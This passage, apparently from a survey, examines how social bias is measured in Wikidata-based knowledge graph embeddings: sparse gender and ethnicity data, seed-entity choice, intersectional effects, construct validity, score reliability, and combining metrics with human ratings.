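Trans people are a difficult case because "transgender female" and "female" are separate entities with separate vectors. A study that selects everyone linked to "female" therefore includes a trans woman only if an editor entered "female" for her. Wikidata records "transgender female" as a subclass of "female", but Schwertmann and colleagues kept only triples whose head is a person, which removes that link from the training data. They also say they cannot reliably distinguish trans people from others among the men and women in their data.

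Many of the gender values in Wikidata don't come from the people themselves. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* describes how bots, as well as human editors, have filled them in, with the bots choosing "male" or "female" from first names. These bots mislabel every non-binary person, however accurate they are for everyone else. They also tie gender to first names in the training data, so a test of gender bias on these entries partly measures bias by first name.

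### How many people have each trait

In 2015, *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* found 131 people with a gender value other than "male" or "female" among about 2.5 million Wikidata entries. Of these, 89 were trans women and 20 were trans men. Schwertmann and colleagues, using data from 2022, found fewer than 500 among 1.5 million people, or at most 0.03%. Their paper gives 0.005%, but that appears to be the share of all triples in the graph, not of gender facts. They compare their figure with an outside estimate that 0.1–2% of people have other gender identities. With the corrected figure, Wikidata's share is too low by a factor of 3 to 60, rather than 20 to 400.

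The most recent counts come from *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, an audit of 6.5 million people based on data from August 2026. Of those with a recorded gender, 71.27% are male, 28.71% are female and 0.02% (about 1,000 people) are non-binary or trans. By comparison, Metilli and Paolini report that 2.9% of the editors who answered a 2021 survey were non-binary.

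Gender is still by far the best documented of the traits that a bias study might use:

| Trait | People with a recorded value | Share of all people |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 5,222,308 | 80.3% |
| Citizenship | 2,489,203 | 38.3% |
| Ethnicity | 78,065 | 1.2% |
| Sexual orientation | 15,240 | 0.2% |

The people with a recorded value are also unrepresentative. Among those with a recorded sexual orientation, 75.5% are not heterosexual. Wikidata requires a source in which the person unambiguously states their orientation or, after their death, wide agreement among historians. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* points out that heterosexual people don't have to come out, so few sources state their orientation. A test that contrasted "heterosexual" with "gay" would therefore depend on the roughly 3,700 people recorded as heterosexual.

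### Jewish compared with whom

Gender has two large groups in the graph, but ethnicity and nationality have many, and a group's score depends on which other group it is compared with. Fisher and colleagues compared "Jewish" only with "African American". They explain that a researcher could instead subtract the average score of all the other groups, but they didn't because the result would depend heavily on which groups were included, and rare groups have noisy vectors.

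How much it depends on them follows from the formula. With TransE and a dot product, the update-based score for "Jewish" against all other groups is

change = α (Jewish − average of the other groups) · occupation

This is simply the average of all the two-way scores, so a single two-way score can be far from it. Suppose the dot products with "publisher" are 5 for Jewish, 1 for African American, 9 for German and 8 for Greek. Suppose also that the graph has 800 African Americans, 100 Germans and 100 Greeks, and that the step size is 0.01:

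| "Jewish" compared with | Calculation | Score for publisher |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.01 × (5 − 1) | 0.040 |
| German | 0.01 × (5 − 9) | −0.040 |
| The three groups, equally weighted | 0.01 × (5 − 6) | −0.010 |
| The three groups, weighted by size | 0.01 × (5 − 2.5) | 0.025 |

Publisher scores as a Jewish occupation in two rows and a non-Jewish one in the other two, although all four rows use the same vectors. Neither kind of average is clearly right. Equal weights let small groups with noisy vectors count as much as large ones, while weighting by size makes the result depend on whom editors have added. Publishing the dot product for each group would be a simple improvement, because readers could then calculate any contrast by subtraction.

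The published lists suggest that the contrast with "African American" partly measures nationality. Fisher and colleagues separately compared the United States with the United Kingdom, and four of the twenty most American occupations in that comparison (Canadian football player, pornographic actor, dancer and civil rights advocate) are also among the twenty most African American. Two unrelated lists drawn from hundreds of occupations would rarely share that many. Comparing African Americans with Jewish Americans would remove much of this effect, if enough people in the graph have both facts recorded.

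Choosing the right entity can be hard even for a single group. Fisher and colleagues found 1,588 people with the ethnicity "Jewish" in 2019. In the 2026 audit, "Ashkenazi Jewish" is among the four most common ethnicities, at 14.1% of recorded values, or about 11,000 people. If these are separate entities, as the labels suggest, the seed "Jewish" would now leave out most of the Jewish people whose ethnicity is recorded in the graph.

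### People who share two traits

A study might test gender and ethnicity separately and add the results, but this can miss a problem that affects only people who share two traits. Suppose a link predictor looks for the 980 lawyers in a test set:

| Group | Lawyers | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men from the ethnic majority | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Women from the ethnic majority | 180 | 144 | 80% |
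| Men from an ethnic minority | 180 | 144 | 80% |
| Women from an ethnic minority | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Recall is 80% for all men and 75% for all women, and it is also 80% for the majority and 75% for the minority. Minority women are 50 points behind majority men, not the 10 points found by adding the two 5-point gaps. Their low recall has little effect on the averages because they make up only 20 of the 200 women and 20 of the 200 minority lawyers.

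The update-based score is limited in a more basic way because it can't detect an effect specific to people who share two traits. With TransE and a dot product, moving a person towards "female" and then towards "African American" changes the score for lawyer by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. If the first step changes it by −0.01 and the second by −0.02, both together change it by −0.03, whatever the graph records about African American women. The same is true of DistMult and ComplEx, because their scores are also linear in the person's vector.

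A researcher could instead use the vectors of real people, for example by comparing the average vector of African American women with the averages for African American men and for other American women. The audit's percentages imply about 17,500 African Americans, 36.5% of them women, and these roughly 6,400 women are enough for the comparison. The researcher would still need to match the groups carefully by occupation, because their averages also reflect other differences between them.

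None of the nine studies in the table reports such a test, but the audit measures how well Wikidata covers some combinations of traits. Its disparity ratio is a group's share of the people in Wikidata divided by its share of a reference population, so 1 means proportional coverage. The ratio is 0.57 for women but only 0.11 for women from outside Western Europe and North America. According to the audit, these women are more under-represented than either trait alone would indicate.

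The figure of 0.11 is hard to interpret. People from outside Western Europe and North America account for about 47% of citizenship statements and 86% of the world's population. If 28.7% of them were women, as in Wikidata overall, the women's ratio would be about 0.31, which is lower than the ratio for either trait alone because the two shortfalls multiply. The further drop to 0.11 could mean that women are especially rare among these entries, but much of it may come from missing citizenship facts. Only 38% of people have a recorded citizenship, and counting everyone else in the total would reduce 0.31 to 0.12.

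Missing facts can also make people with a particular combination of traits nearly impossible to find. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* searched Wikidata for leaders of LGBTQ religious movements profiled in a specialist online archive. About two thirds had no entry. Among the entries for people not identified as allies, only 19 (9.6%) recorded both a religion and a queer identity. Those 19 are about 3% of all the profiles, although nearly everyone in the archive is there because of this combination.

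### Changing the seeds in word embeddings

Researchers who study word embeddings can check how much their results depend on the seed words, because a language has many words for the same group. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 influential papers and found that the choice of seeds can change a study's conclusion.

One experiment tested whether reviewers portray women more negatively in some genres of books than in others. It used separate embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, and measured how close different sets of female seeds were to a list of unpleasant words. The results were consistent across seed sets for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so some sets showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none.

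Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well pairs of seed sets separate the groups they represent. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between two sets and took the distance between the sets' average ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. One pair of female and male sets scored 0.909. A pair of Black and white surname sets scored only 0.050, because both sets contain common American surnames such as Harris and Robinson. A bias score built on those surnames would barely measure racial bias.

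In their third test, Antoniak and Mimno examined the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which extracts a gender direction from word pairs such as man–woman. When they shuffled the same words into different pairs, the single dominant direction disappeared. For social class, the shuffled pairs produced a stronger direction than the intended pairs, such as richest–poorest.

Graph studies avoid some of these problems because "female" is a single entity, with no synonyms and no pairing. But it also means researchers can't do the easiest check, which is to repeat the test with a second entity for women. They could use first names instead, because Wikidata treats them as entities. For example, they could take the differences between ten male and ten female names and see whether these rank occupations in the same order as male − female. Strong agreement would suggest that the ranking doesn't depend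 on one pair of vectors, though the evidence would be weaker where bots had inferred people's gender from those same names.

### Whether the data are too scarce

Schwertmann and colleagues defend including only men and women because their data on people of other genders are too scarce. They argue that a bias analysis is still worthwhile if researchers state this limit clearly. They are correct about the scarcity in their own test, which uses 1,020 facts. If 0.03% of these concerned people of other genders, there would be about 0.3 such facts on average.

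With a different test design, the same graph could have supported a rough comparison that included people of other genders. The full version has about 0.73 occupation facts per person, which suggests around 350 facts about this group, more than twice the 149 about women in the actual test. If the researchers had put all of these in the test set, they could have estimated recall for the group as a whole to within about 5 percentage points. The data would be too scarce for separate results by occupation, and combining trans, non-binary and intersex people could hide differences among them.

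The argument is also weaker than it seems for scores based on vectors. Fisher and colleagues score any occupation with at least 20 people, and Das and colleagues require only one man and one woman. A gender entity linked to a few hundred people would have more training data than many of these occupations. However, noise in a seed matters more than noise in an occupation because it affects every score.

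A more serious problem is that most people recorded as non-binary are probably alive today, whereas the men in Wikidata come from many centuries. Comparing "male" with "non-binary" would therefore partly separate historical occupations from modern ones, and "YouTuber" might look non-binary merely because it is recent. Restricting the comparison to people born in the same decades would help but leave even fewer people. Privacy is another limit, as noted in the audit, because filling the gaps could mean publishing facts that people have chosen not to disclose.

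Scarcity is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed scores for small groups, but a group's absence is also a finding about the graph, and bias scores detect it poorly. If someone deleted nine out of ten women from Wikidata at random, the share of the remaining women in each occupation would stay about the same. So would Bourli's data score, which subtracts this share from the corresponding share of men. A group with no entity in the graph has no vector to measure. Detecting either kind of absence requires comparing the graph's counts with an outside population, as the audit's disparity ratio does.

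Link prediction could make the absence worse. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) surveyed non-binary people about the harms of treating gender as binary, and warned of a cycle in which technology keeps erasing their identities. In Wikidata, 1.28 million people have no recorded gender. If 0.02% of them are non-binary or trans, a link predictor that filled each gap with its top answer would probably label nearly all of these roughly 260 people "male" or "female". These errors would lower its overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

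## Whether the scores measure social bias

All six studies call their scores measures of bias, but their programs calculate distances, dot products and error rates. Social scientists face the same gap whenever they measure something abstract, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts their methods for computer science. It distinguishes a construct, the abstract property a researcher wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns data into a number.

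One of their examples shows how a correct calculation can measure the wrong thing. Some US healthcare providers choose patients for extra care with software that predicts each patient's future costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs, and even perfect cost predictions would have understated their needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such program picked were Black.

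Jacobs and Wallach judge a measure by its reliability (whether similar inputs give similar scores) and its construct validity, which they divide into seven types:

| Type of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? |
| Content | Does the procedure cover every relevant part of the construct, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? |
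| Discriminant | Do the scores pick up other constructs by accident? |
| Predictive | Do the scores predict related facts that did not go into them? |
| Hypothesis | Do the scores support known or interesting hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a measure can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Kraft and Usbeck recommended the framework for graph embeddings in 2022. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and links random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity.

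### Plausible lists and missing content

Most of the evidence for the graph scores concerns face validity. Fisher and colleagues found that banker scored toward male and nurse toward female, and Keidar and colleagues recognised a historical stereotype in their English and American professions. Kraft and Usbeck observe that researchers mostly accept a bias measure when its results intuitively match stereotypes.

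Such checks are more useful for rejecting a bad measure than for confirming a good one. Fisher and colleagues dropped the comparison of Barack and Michelle Obama partly because it made military commander a female occupation. But readers can explain many results after the fact. The twenty most male occupations in Wikidata include forestry scientist, chess composer and luthier. Few people would have named these in advance as male stereotypes, but they don't look wrong on the list. A fairer check would mix the top occupations with random ones and ask people who don't know the scores to pick out the stereotypes.

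Content validity is a bigger problem. Fisher and colleagues adopt a definition of bias as "prejudice in favor or against a person, group, or thing" that people consider unfair. But they measure how strongly a model associates occupations with groups, which involves neither prejudice nor a judgment of unfairness. Kraft and Usbeck found that most studies of knowledge graphs have no clear working definition of social bias.

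They also argue that a measure of gender bias should cover non-binary gender and distinguish hostile from benevolent sexism. Hostile sexism is open antipathy, such as the belief that women are too incompetent to lead. Benevolent sexism sounds kind but is patronising, such as the belief that women are naturally caring and need protection. A single number per occupation can't make this distinction, because a female score for "nurse" fits the belief that women are born carers, the belief that they are not clever enough to be doctors, and the fact that most nurses in the graph are women.

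The occupation scores don't reflect other biases because those lie in a graph's ontology, the rules for its types of entity and relation. Kraft and Usbeck mention rules about how many people a person can be married to, and the decision to classify someone as a terrorist or a protester. Fisher and colleagues' score linking "terrorist" to Islam relies on that classification. If editors had entered some of the same people as militants or protesters, the score would have changed even though those people had done nothing different.

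Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a formula uses only relevant inputs and combines them correctly. The projection and the update-based score depend on the length of an occupation's vector, which has no obvious connection to prejudice. With TransE and a dot product, both scores also simply add the effects of gender and ethnicity, which rules out any bias specific to, say, African American women.

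### When agreement between measures is informative

Testing convergent validity requires comparing a measure with one that has already been validated, and work on graph embeddings has no obvious candidate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between unvalidated measures can be misleading. Their example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS counts arrests as crimes, so it would probably agree with any other program that does the same, even though both would miss crimes that led to no arrest and include false arrests.

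An extreme case of this in graph studies is TransE with a dot product, where the projection and the update-based score rank occupations identically because they are nearly the same formula. A correlation of 1 between the two scores would follow from the algebra and provide no evidence about bias.

Agreement between measures that work differently would be stronger evidence, but such measures agree poorly. Keidar and colleagues' prediction-based and vector-based scores often ranked relations differently, and Das and colleagues found that lists from TransE and ComplEx barely overlapped. This doesn't show which measure is wrong. A model can associate engineering with men and still find female engineers as reliably as male ones, so an association score and a recall gap may correctly measure two different things. The disagreement is a problem mainly when someone reports either number as "the bias"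 of an embedding.

### Nun, queen consort and nurse

A score for gender bias should separate occupations that are female by definition from those that are female by custom or stereotype. Fisher and colleagues' Wikidata scores don't:

| Occupation | Score towards female | Women's share of holders | Female by definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nun | 0.174 | 99.5% | yes |
| Homekeeper | 0.120 | 99.7% | no |
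| Queen consort | 0.115 | 100% | yes |
| Nurse | 0.108 | 90% | no |
| Woman of letters | 0.107 | 94% | yes |
| Abbess | 0.103 | 100% | yes |
| Fashion model | 0.098 | 99% | no |

Nurse lies between queen consort and abbess, so no cut-off can separate it from both. The gender ratio doesn't help either. The graph lists ten men as women of letters and eight as nuns, presumably by mistake, and by this measure "fashion model" is more female than "woman of letters".

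The scores slightly separate occupations that are female by definition from those that are not, but not nearly well enough to classify individual occupations. Of the twenty most female occupations, five are clearly female by definition (the four in the table and princess), and eight clearly are not, including feminist, activist and textile artist. In the 40 possible pairings of one from each group, the occupation that is female by definition has the higher score 28 times, compared with 20 expected by chance.

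"Nun" and "nurse" both acquire their gender association from triples about the people who hold these occupations. Because both scores use only the direction male − female, they cannot distinguish a dictionary meaning from a social pattern. That distinction requires outside information, such as ratings like those that Bolukbasi and colleagues collected from crowd workers.

Research on language models has found a similar difficulty, though these models have a very different structure and the evidence doesn't transfer directly to graphs. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguish factual gender, as in sister and "she", from stereotypical gender, as in nurse and "she". They wrote thousands of prompts of both kinds and looked for the circuits behind the answers in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. A circuit is a small part of a network that can by itself reproduce most of the model's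 behaviour on a task, here at least 80%.

The circuits for factual and stereotypical gender overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for predicting the gender of people such as "the nurse" also fully reproduced the model's behaviour on prompts where a pronoun indicates the gender, such as "She identifies as".

Veloso and Schütze then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to Llama's stereotyped answers about gender. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the expected answer and of a neutral one such as "they" or "person":

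| Type of prompt | Expected answer, before and after | Neutral answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 67.7 → 47.0 | 3.4 → 29.2 |
| Factual | 91.5 → 79.9 | 1.3 → 7.8 |

They conclude that the two kinds of gender are severely entangled. The entanglement looks only partial, though, since stereotyped answers fell by about 21 points and correct factual answers by about 12. Still, with only stereotypical prompts, the change would have looked like a success and the drop in correct factual answers would have been missed. A projection score has the same problem when researchers use it to judge debiasing, because it would improve just as much if the embedding lost the fact that nuns are women.

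### From vector scores to applications

If a vector score measures something that matters, it should predict which systems treat people differently. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this for word embeddings. They used the Word Embedding Association Test as the vector score and compared it with bias in two applications:

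- Coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system links "she" to the nurse.
- Hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. A biased system catches abuse of one group more reliably than abuse of another.

To vary the bias in the embeddings, they removed selected sentences from the training text, or moved selected word vectors closer together or further apart. After each change they measured the vector score again, retrained the application and measured its precision and recall gaps. They did this for hundreds of models.

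No relationship held across all the conditions. For coreference, the two kinds of bias had a moderate positive correlation in word2vec embeddings but none in fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was positive when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered the vectors and negative when they altered the text. They advise other researchers to test applications directly instead of relying on vector scores for this purpose.

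Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the comparison was often between different biases. One of the word lists, for instance, tested whether boys are associated with mathematics and girls with the arts, but the coreference test was about doctors and secretaries. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings for each comparison and added word lists drawn from the application tests themselves. The rank correlations between the association test and the application gaps were:

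| Application bias | Original word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

So a vector score can predict bias in some applications, but only with the right words. The embeddings differed because Katô and Miyao had altered them using expanded versions of the same word lists. Ordinary embeddings may not vary in the same way, so even the high correlations may not hold for them. An association score of zero also didn't mean the system was unbiased. At zero, the coreference system's F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones.

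The mismatch that Katô and Miyao found is less likely in graph embeddings, because most of the bias scores concern occupations and a link predictor uses the same vectors to predict occupations. But a vector score leaves out the margin by which a model rates one occupation above another. Suppose that changing a person from female to male raises the model's rating of engineer by 0.3 relative to nurse. This changes the prediction from nurse to engineer if the person's other facts put nurse ahead by 0.1, but not if they put nurse ahead by 2.0. The same bias score could therefore accompany many gendered errors in one graph and almost none in another.

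Keidar and colleagues calculated both kinds of score for the same four embeddings, which allows a very small test. If the update-based score predicted the demographic parity gap, embeddings that score high on one should score high on the other. The rank correlations are −0.4 for gender, −0.8 for languages and 0.4 for nationality. Four embeddings are too few to establish anything, and the update-based score has no common unit across models. A better test would retrain one model on many versions of a graph with different gender balances, then check whether the vector scores and the recall gaps rise and fall together.

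Hypothesis validity is close to predictive validity, and Jacobs and Wallach admit that the boundary is unclear. Das and Soni's division between the Global North and South is the most ambitious hypothesis drawn from the graph scores, but differences in the amount of data per country could also explain it. A more controlled hypothesis would concern change over time. If women entered medicine in large numbers during the twentieth century, an embedding trained on people born in the 1960s should give "physician" a less male score than one trained on people born in the 1880s.

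### Repeating the measurement

A score that changes whenever someone repeats the measurement can't be valid for much. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whose "value-added" score, a measure of effectiveness based on students' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Embeddings can be unstable too, because training starts from random vectors.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained 32 sets of word embeddings for each combination of three text collections and two training methods, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the starting vectors. They calculated bias scores with 23 gendered word pairs and three scoring rules. One compares cosines, one projects a word onto the difference between the pair's vectors, and one counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean male or female.

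Scores were mostly stable across random seeds. For most words, the reliability coefficient was above 0.6, where 1 means the random seed made no difference. Scores for rare words were less stable. In one set of embeddings, the share of words with a coefficient below 0.5 was about ten times as high in the full vocabulary as among 10,000 common words.

Results were also fairly consistent across the gendered pairs and across related words, such as "poetry" and "drama" for the arts, but the consistency depended on the text. For example, the words for mathematics gave consistent scores in a science forum but inconsistent ones in a history forum.

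The three scoring rules did not agree well by the researchers' measure of consistency, although the correlations between them were high, from 0.84 to 0.92. Differences in scale may explain part of this. If one rule gave every word ten times the score of another, the two would have a correlation of 1 but a consistency of only 0.20, unless the researchers rescaled the scores first. With such differences in scale, the choice of rule would matter little for a study that only ranks words, but a lot for one that interprets the size of a score. The training method accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the rules agreed on a word.

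Graph embeddings may be less reliable than word embeddings, because many of the occupations in these studies are held by few people and so resemble rare words. Retraining would be a simple check. Each run can orient its space differently, so vectors from two runs are not directly comparable, but dot products between vectors from the same run do not depend on orientation and can be compared across runs.

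Low reliability also makes validity harder to establish, because noise weakens every correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If bias scores had a reliability of 0.6, human ratings of stereotypes had a reliability of 0.9, and the true correlation between the two were 0.8, the observed correlation would be only about 0.59. A low observed correlation could therefore mean that a measure is invalid, or only that it is noisy.

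### Weak bias and random variation

Kraft and Usbeck point out that researchers rarely explain how to interpret their scores, so the line between weak bias and random variation is mostly vague. Fisher and colleagues and Keidar and colleagues print single numbers without error bars. Imagine that someone retrained an embedding five times and got these scores:

| Occupation | Scores in five runs | Average | 95% confidence interval |
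|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 0.12, 0.09, 0.15, 0.11, 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Archivist | 0.02, −0.03, 0.05, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |

Banker leans male in every run, but archivist may lean slightly male, slightly female or neither way. A paper based on the third run alone would have reported 0.05 for archivist, and its readers could not have known that the score could easily have been negative.

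Printing only the top of a ranking makes this worse. If 1,000 occupations had no gender bias and noise alone gave their scores a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would still be about 0.10 and the twentieth highest about 0.06, and the list would look like evidence of bias. Fisher and colleagues' lists can't be pure noise, because all twenty of the occupations ranked most female have more women than men in a graph where most of the people are men. Less extreme scores and the order within the lists are much more doubtful.

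Retraining accounts for only one source of noise. Another is which people are in the graph, since editors could easily have added a different set of bankers. A researcher could estimate this effect by retraining on random samples of the people in the graph. Katô and Miyao did something similar for applications, training each system ten times on unaltered embeddings to get error bars.

Error bars would show whether a score differs from zero, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A useful threshold for harm would have to come from the application, for example from how many people's predicted occupations change when only their gender changes.

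### Accurate records and unfair inferences

Even if a score passed all these tests and reliably measured how strongly a model links men to the US presidency, people could disagree about whether the link is a bias. All 45 people who have held the office are men. On one view, a model that reflects this is accurate, and it needs to predict "male" if it is used to fill in the missing gender of a nineteenth-century president.

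Kraft and Usbeck accept that such a graph is factual but object to using it to predict future presidents. They want inference to be based on data that describe the world as it should be, even when the existing data have no sampling errors.

The argument for fairness requires someone to decide how the world should be, which is easier for some offices than for others. Keidar and colleagues cite a paper by Janowicz and colleagues subtitled *Why female presidents are not like female popes*. The Catholic Church excludes women from the papacy, but no law excludes them from the presidency, so the same absence of women in the data supports different conclusions about the two offices.

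Accurate facts don't guarantee an accurate prediction, though the argument for accuracy tends to assume they do. The presidential record doesn't justify a confident forecast even on statistical grounds. Laplace's rule, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives (0 + 1) ÷ (45 + 2), or about 2%, for a woman as the next new president. Even that estimate assumes that nothing relevant has changed since 1789, when women could not vote. A link predictor usually doesn't output a probability, only a ranking, which places "male" above "female" whether the odds are 98 to 2 or 55 to 45.

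A graph can also be a skewed sample even if every fact in it is true. Researcher is the most frequent occupation in Wikidata, but Kraft and Usbeck cite an estimate that only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers. A model trained on Wikidata could therefore greatly overestimate how common researchers are.

Kraft (2025), in *On Knowledge in AI*, criticises the related assumption that facts from a graph are neutral. Engineers add such facts to language models partly to reduce bias, but in her analysis, models with added knowledge from Wikidata were still biased. She also found that several popular question-answering benchmarks contain disproportionately many questions about male, Christian or Western entities. A model can therefore get a high accuracy score by doing well on questions about these entities.

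Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, one that people understand in several conflicting ways. They argue that many disputes about formulas are disputes about values, including the best-known one, over the COMPAS program. Journalists showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were correct. A program with imperfect predictions cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates, so choosing a standard means deciding which errors matter more.

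The graph measures also support different claims, and none of them establishes unfairness without a further judgment about when gender should matter:

| Measure | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gender shares counted in the graph | The recorded men and women hold an occupation at different rates | Whether the record represents society |
| Projection or update-based score | The vectors link an occupation to one gender | Whether the link is factual or stereotypical, and whether it changes any prediction |
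| Precision or recall gap | The model is less accurate for one group | Why it is less accurate, and whether the recorded facts are complete |
| Demographic parity gap | The model gives one group a label more often | Whether the difference is an error |
| Same person with a different gender or name | Gender or the name alone changes the answer | How often this happens in actual use |

The recall gap is the natural measure for someone who cares mainly about accuracy, but it is undefined for presidents because the graph has no female presidents for a model to miss. The demographic parity gap can be calculated, but a perfectly accurate record would produce it too. Changing one candidate's gender while keeping every other fact the same comes closest to measuring what Kraft and Usbeck object to, since it shows whether the model rates a candidate as less likely to be president because she is a woman.

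The same result can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another, an issue that falls under consequential validity. If a historian uses the model to complete the records of past officeholders, a strong link between "male" and "president" will rarely cause an error. If a news site uses it to suggest possible future candidates, the same link could push women down the list. The bias score would be the same in both cases, so any decision about debiasing the embedding has to start with how it will be used.

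## Combining several measures with qualitative study

Because single scores have weaknesses, Kraft and Usbeck recommend combining several quantitative measures with qualitative study, and covering demographic traits beyond gender and attributes beyond occupation. In the qualitative study, someone reads the associations a model has learned and considers their social meaning and the model's purpose. Kraft and Usbeck also prefer tests on the intended task, because bias can appear there even when the vectors show none. In an interview about the survey, Kraft added that people who build a graph should choose measures that suit its domain and keep applying them.

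The survey's recommendation to combine several measures with qualitative study is one paragraph long and includes no procedure. The studies of graph embeddings, from Fisher and colleagues to Das and Soni, each cover only part of this recommendation. The best evidence on how the parts work comes from related research on word embeddings, common-sense graphs, language models and benchmarks.

### Asking people to rate associations

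The simplest addition to a numerical test is to have people rate its results, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Their crowd workers judged only 29 of the 150 analogies to be stereotypes, so counting all 150 as evidence of bias would have overstated the number of biased analogies about fivefold. A few raters could have sorted Bourli's list in the same way.

*Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) used human raters to check automatic scores. The researchers took 329 words for nationalities, religions, genders and professions, and collected more than 100,000 triples containing those words from ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense facts. A program turned each triple into a sentence, such as "lawyer is related to dishonest", and hid the group's name so that a classifier's bias about the name could not affect the result. One classifier then scored each sentence's sentiment,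 which is its overall emotional tone, and another scored its regard, which is how it portrays a person or group. A sentence about someone known for kindness who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard.

The sentiment measure classed 4.5% of the ConceptNet sentences as positive or negative, and the regard measure classed 3.4%. Some groups were far above these averages, with up to 30% of their sentences positive in sentiment or 17% negative in regard. Mehrabi and colleagues describe severe disparities between genders, and between professions, in both the number and the tone of the statements. Kraft and Usbeck write in their survey that this study found no significant difference for gender, but their wording is probably a mistake, because Mehrabi and colleagues measured disparity as a variance and did not report a significance test for it.

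Crowd workers then labelled 3,000 of the ConceptNet statements. The sentiment classifier agreed with them 83.1% of the time and the regard classifier 75.4%, which Mehrabi and colleagues consider reasonable. However, their other figures imply that the workers called roughly 80% of the statements neutral, so a program that labelled everything neutral would have done about as well. The results for prejudiced statements are more informative:

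| Classifier | Prejudiced statements it found | "Negative" labels that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 26% | 53% |
| Regard | 70% | 34% |

The sentiment measure missed most of the prejudice, and about two thirds of the negative regard labels were false positives. The percentages for all of ConceptNet are therefore rough estimates. The workers also agreed only modestly with one another (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

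Human ratings also showed a larger benefit from an attempted repair than the classifiers did, along with a loss of quality that the classifiers did not show. Mehrabi and colleagues removed every triple that either classifier had labelled positive or negative, then retrained COMeT, a language model that generates new triples in the style of ConceptNet. The share of neutral output rose by only about half a percentage point on each classifier. When crowd workers judged 3,000 generated triples, the neutral share rose from 55.8% to 60.5%, but their rating of the triples' quality fell from 55.8 to 49.9.

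### Different winners on different tests

Kraft's finding that language models remain biased when engineers add facts from Wikidata comes from *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (2024), which she wrote with Eloïse Soulier and reprinted in her dissertation. Kraft and Soulier compared the language model RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two versions of it with added knowledge from Wikidata, on three tests of stereotypes:

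- SEAT adapts the Word Embedding Association Test to whole sentences. The ideal score is 0.
- CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a nearly identical one about another group. The ideal is 50%.
- StereoSet combines a similar preference with the model's ability to reject irrelevant answers. The ideal is 100.

| Test | Trait | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
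| SEAT | Average | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| | Gender | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| | Race | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| | Religion | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Average | 58.7 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| | Gender | 60.2 | 59.4 | 54.4 |
| | Race | 63.6 | 64.9 | 64.5 |
| | Religion | 60.0 | 50.5 | 58.1 |
| StereoSet | Overall | 67.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| | Gender | 60.5 | 68.6 | 70.4 |
| | Race | 68.9 | 64.0 | 65.1 |
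| | Religion | 62.9 | 68.3 | 69.8 |

On average across traits, CoLAKE is the least biased model on SEAT, KEPLER on CrowS-Pairs and RoBERTa on StereoSet. The tests agree more on individual traits. CoLAKE does best on gender in all three tests, and RoBERTa does best on race in all three, though sometimes by a small margin. Only the religion results remain confusing, because KEPLER has by far the worst SEAT score but a nearly ideal CrowS-Pairs score. Kraft and Soulier tested only one trained copy of each model, so chance may explain some of the differences.

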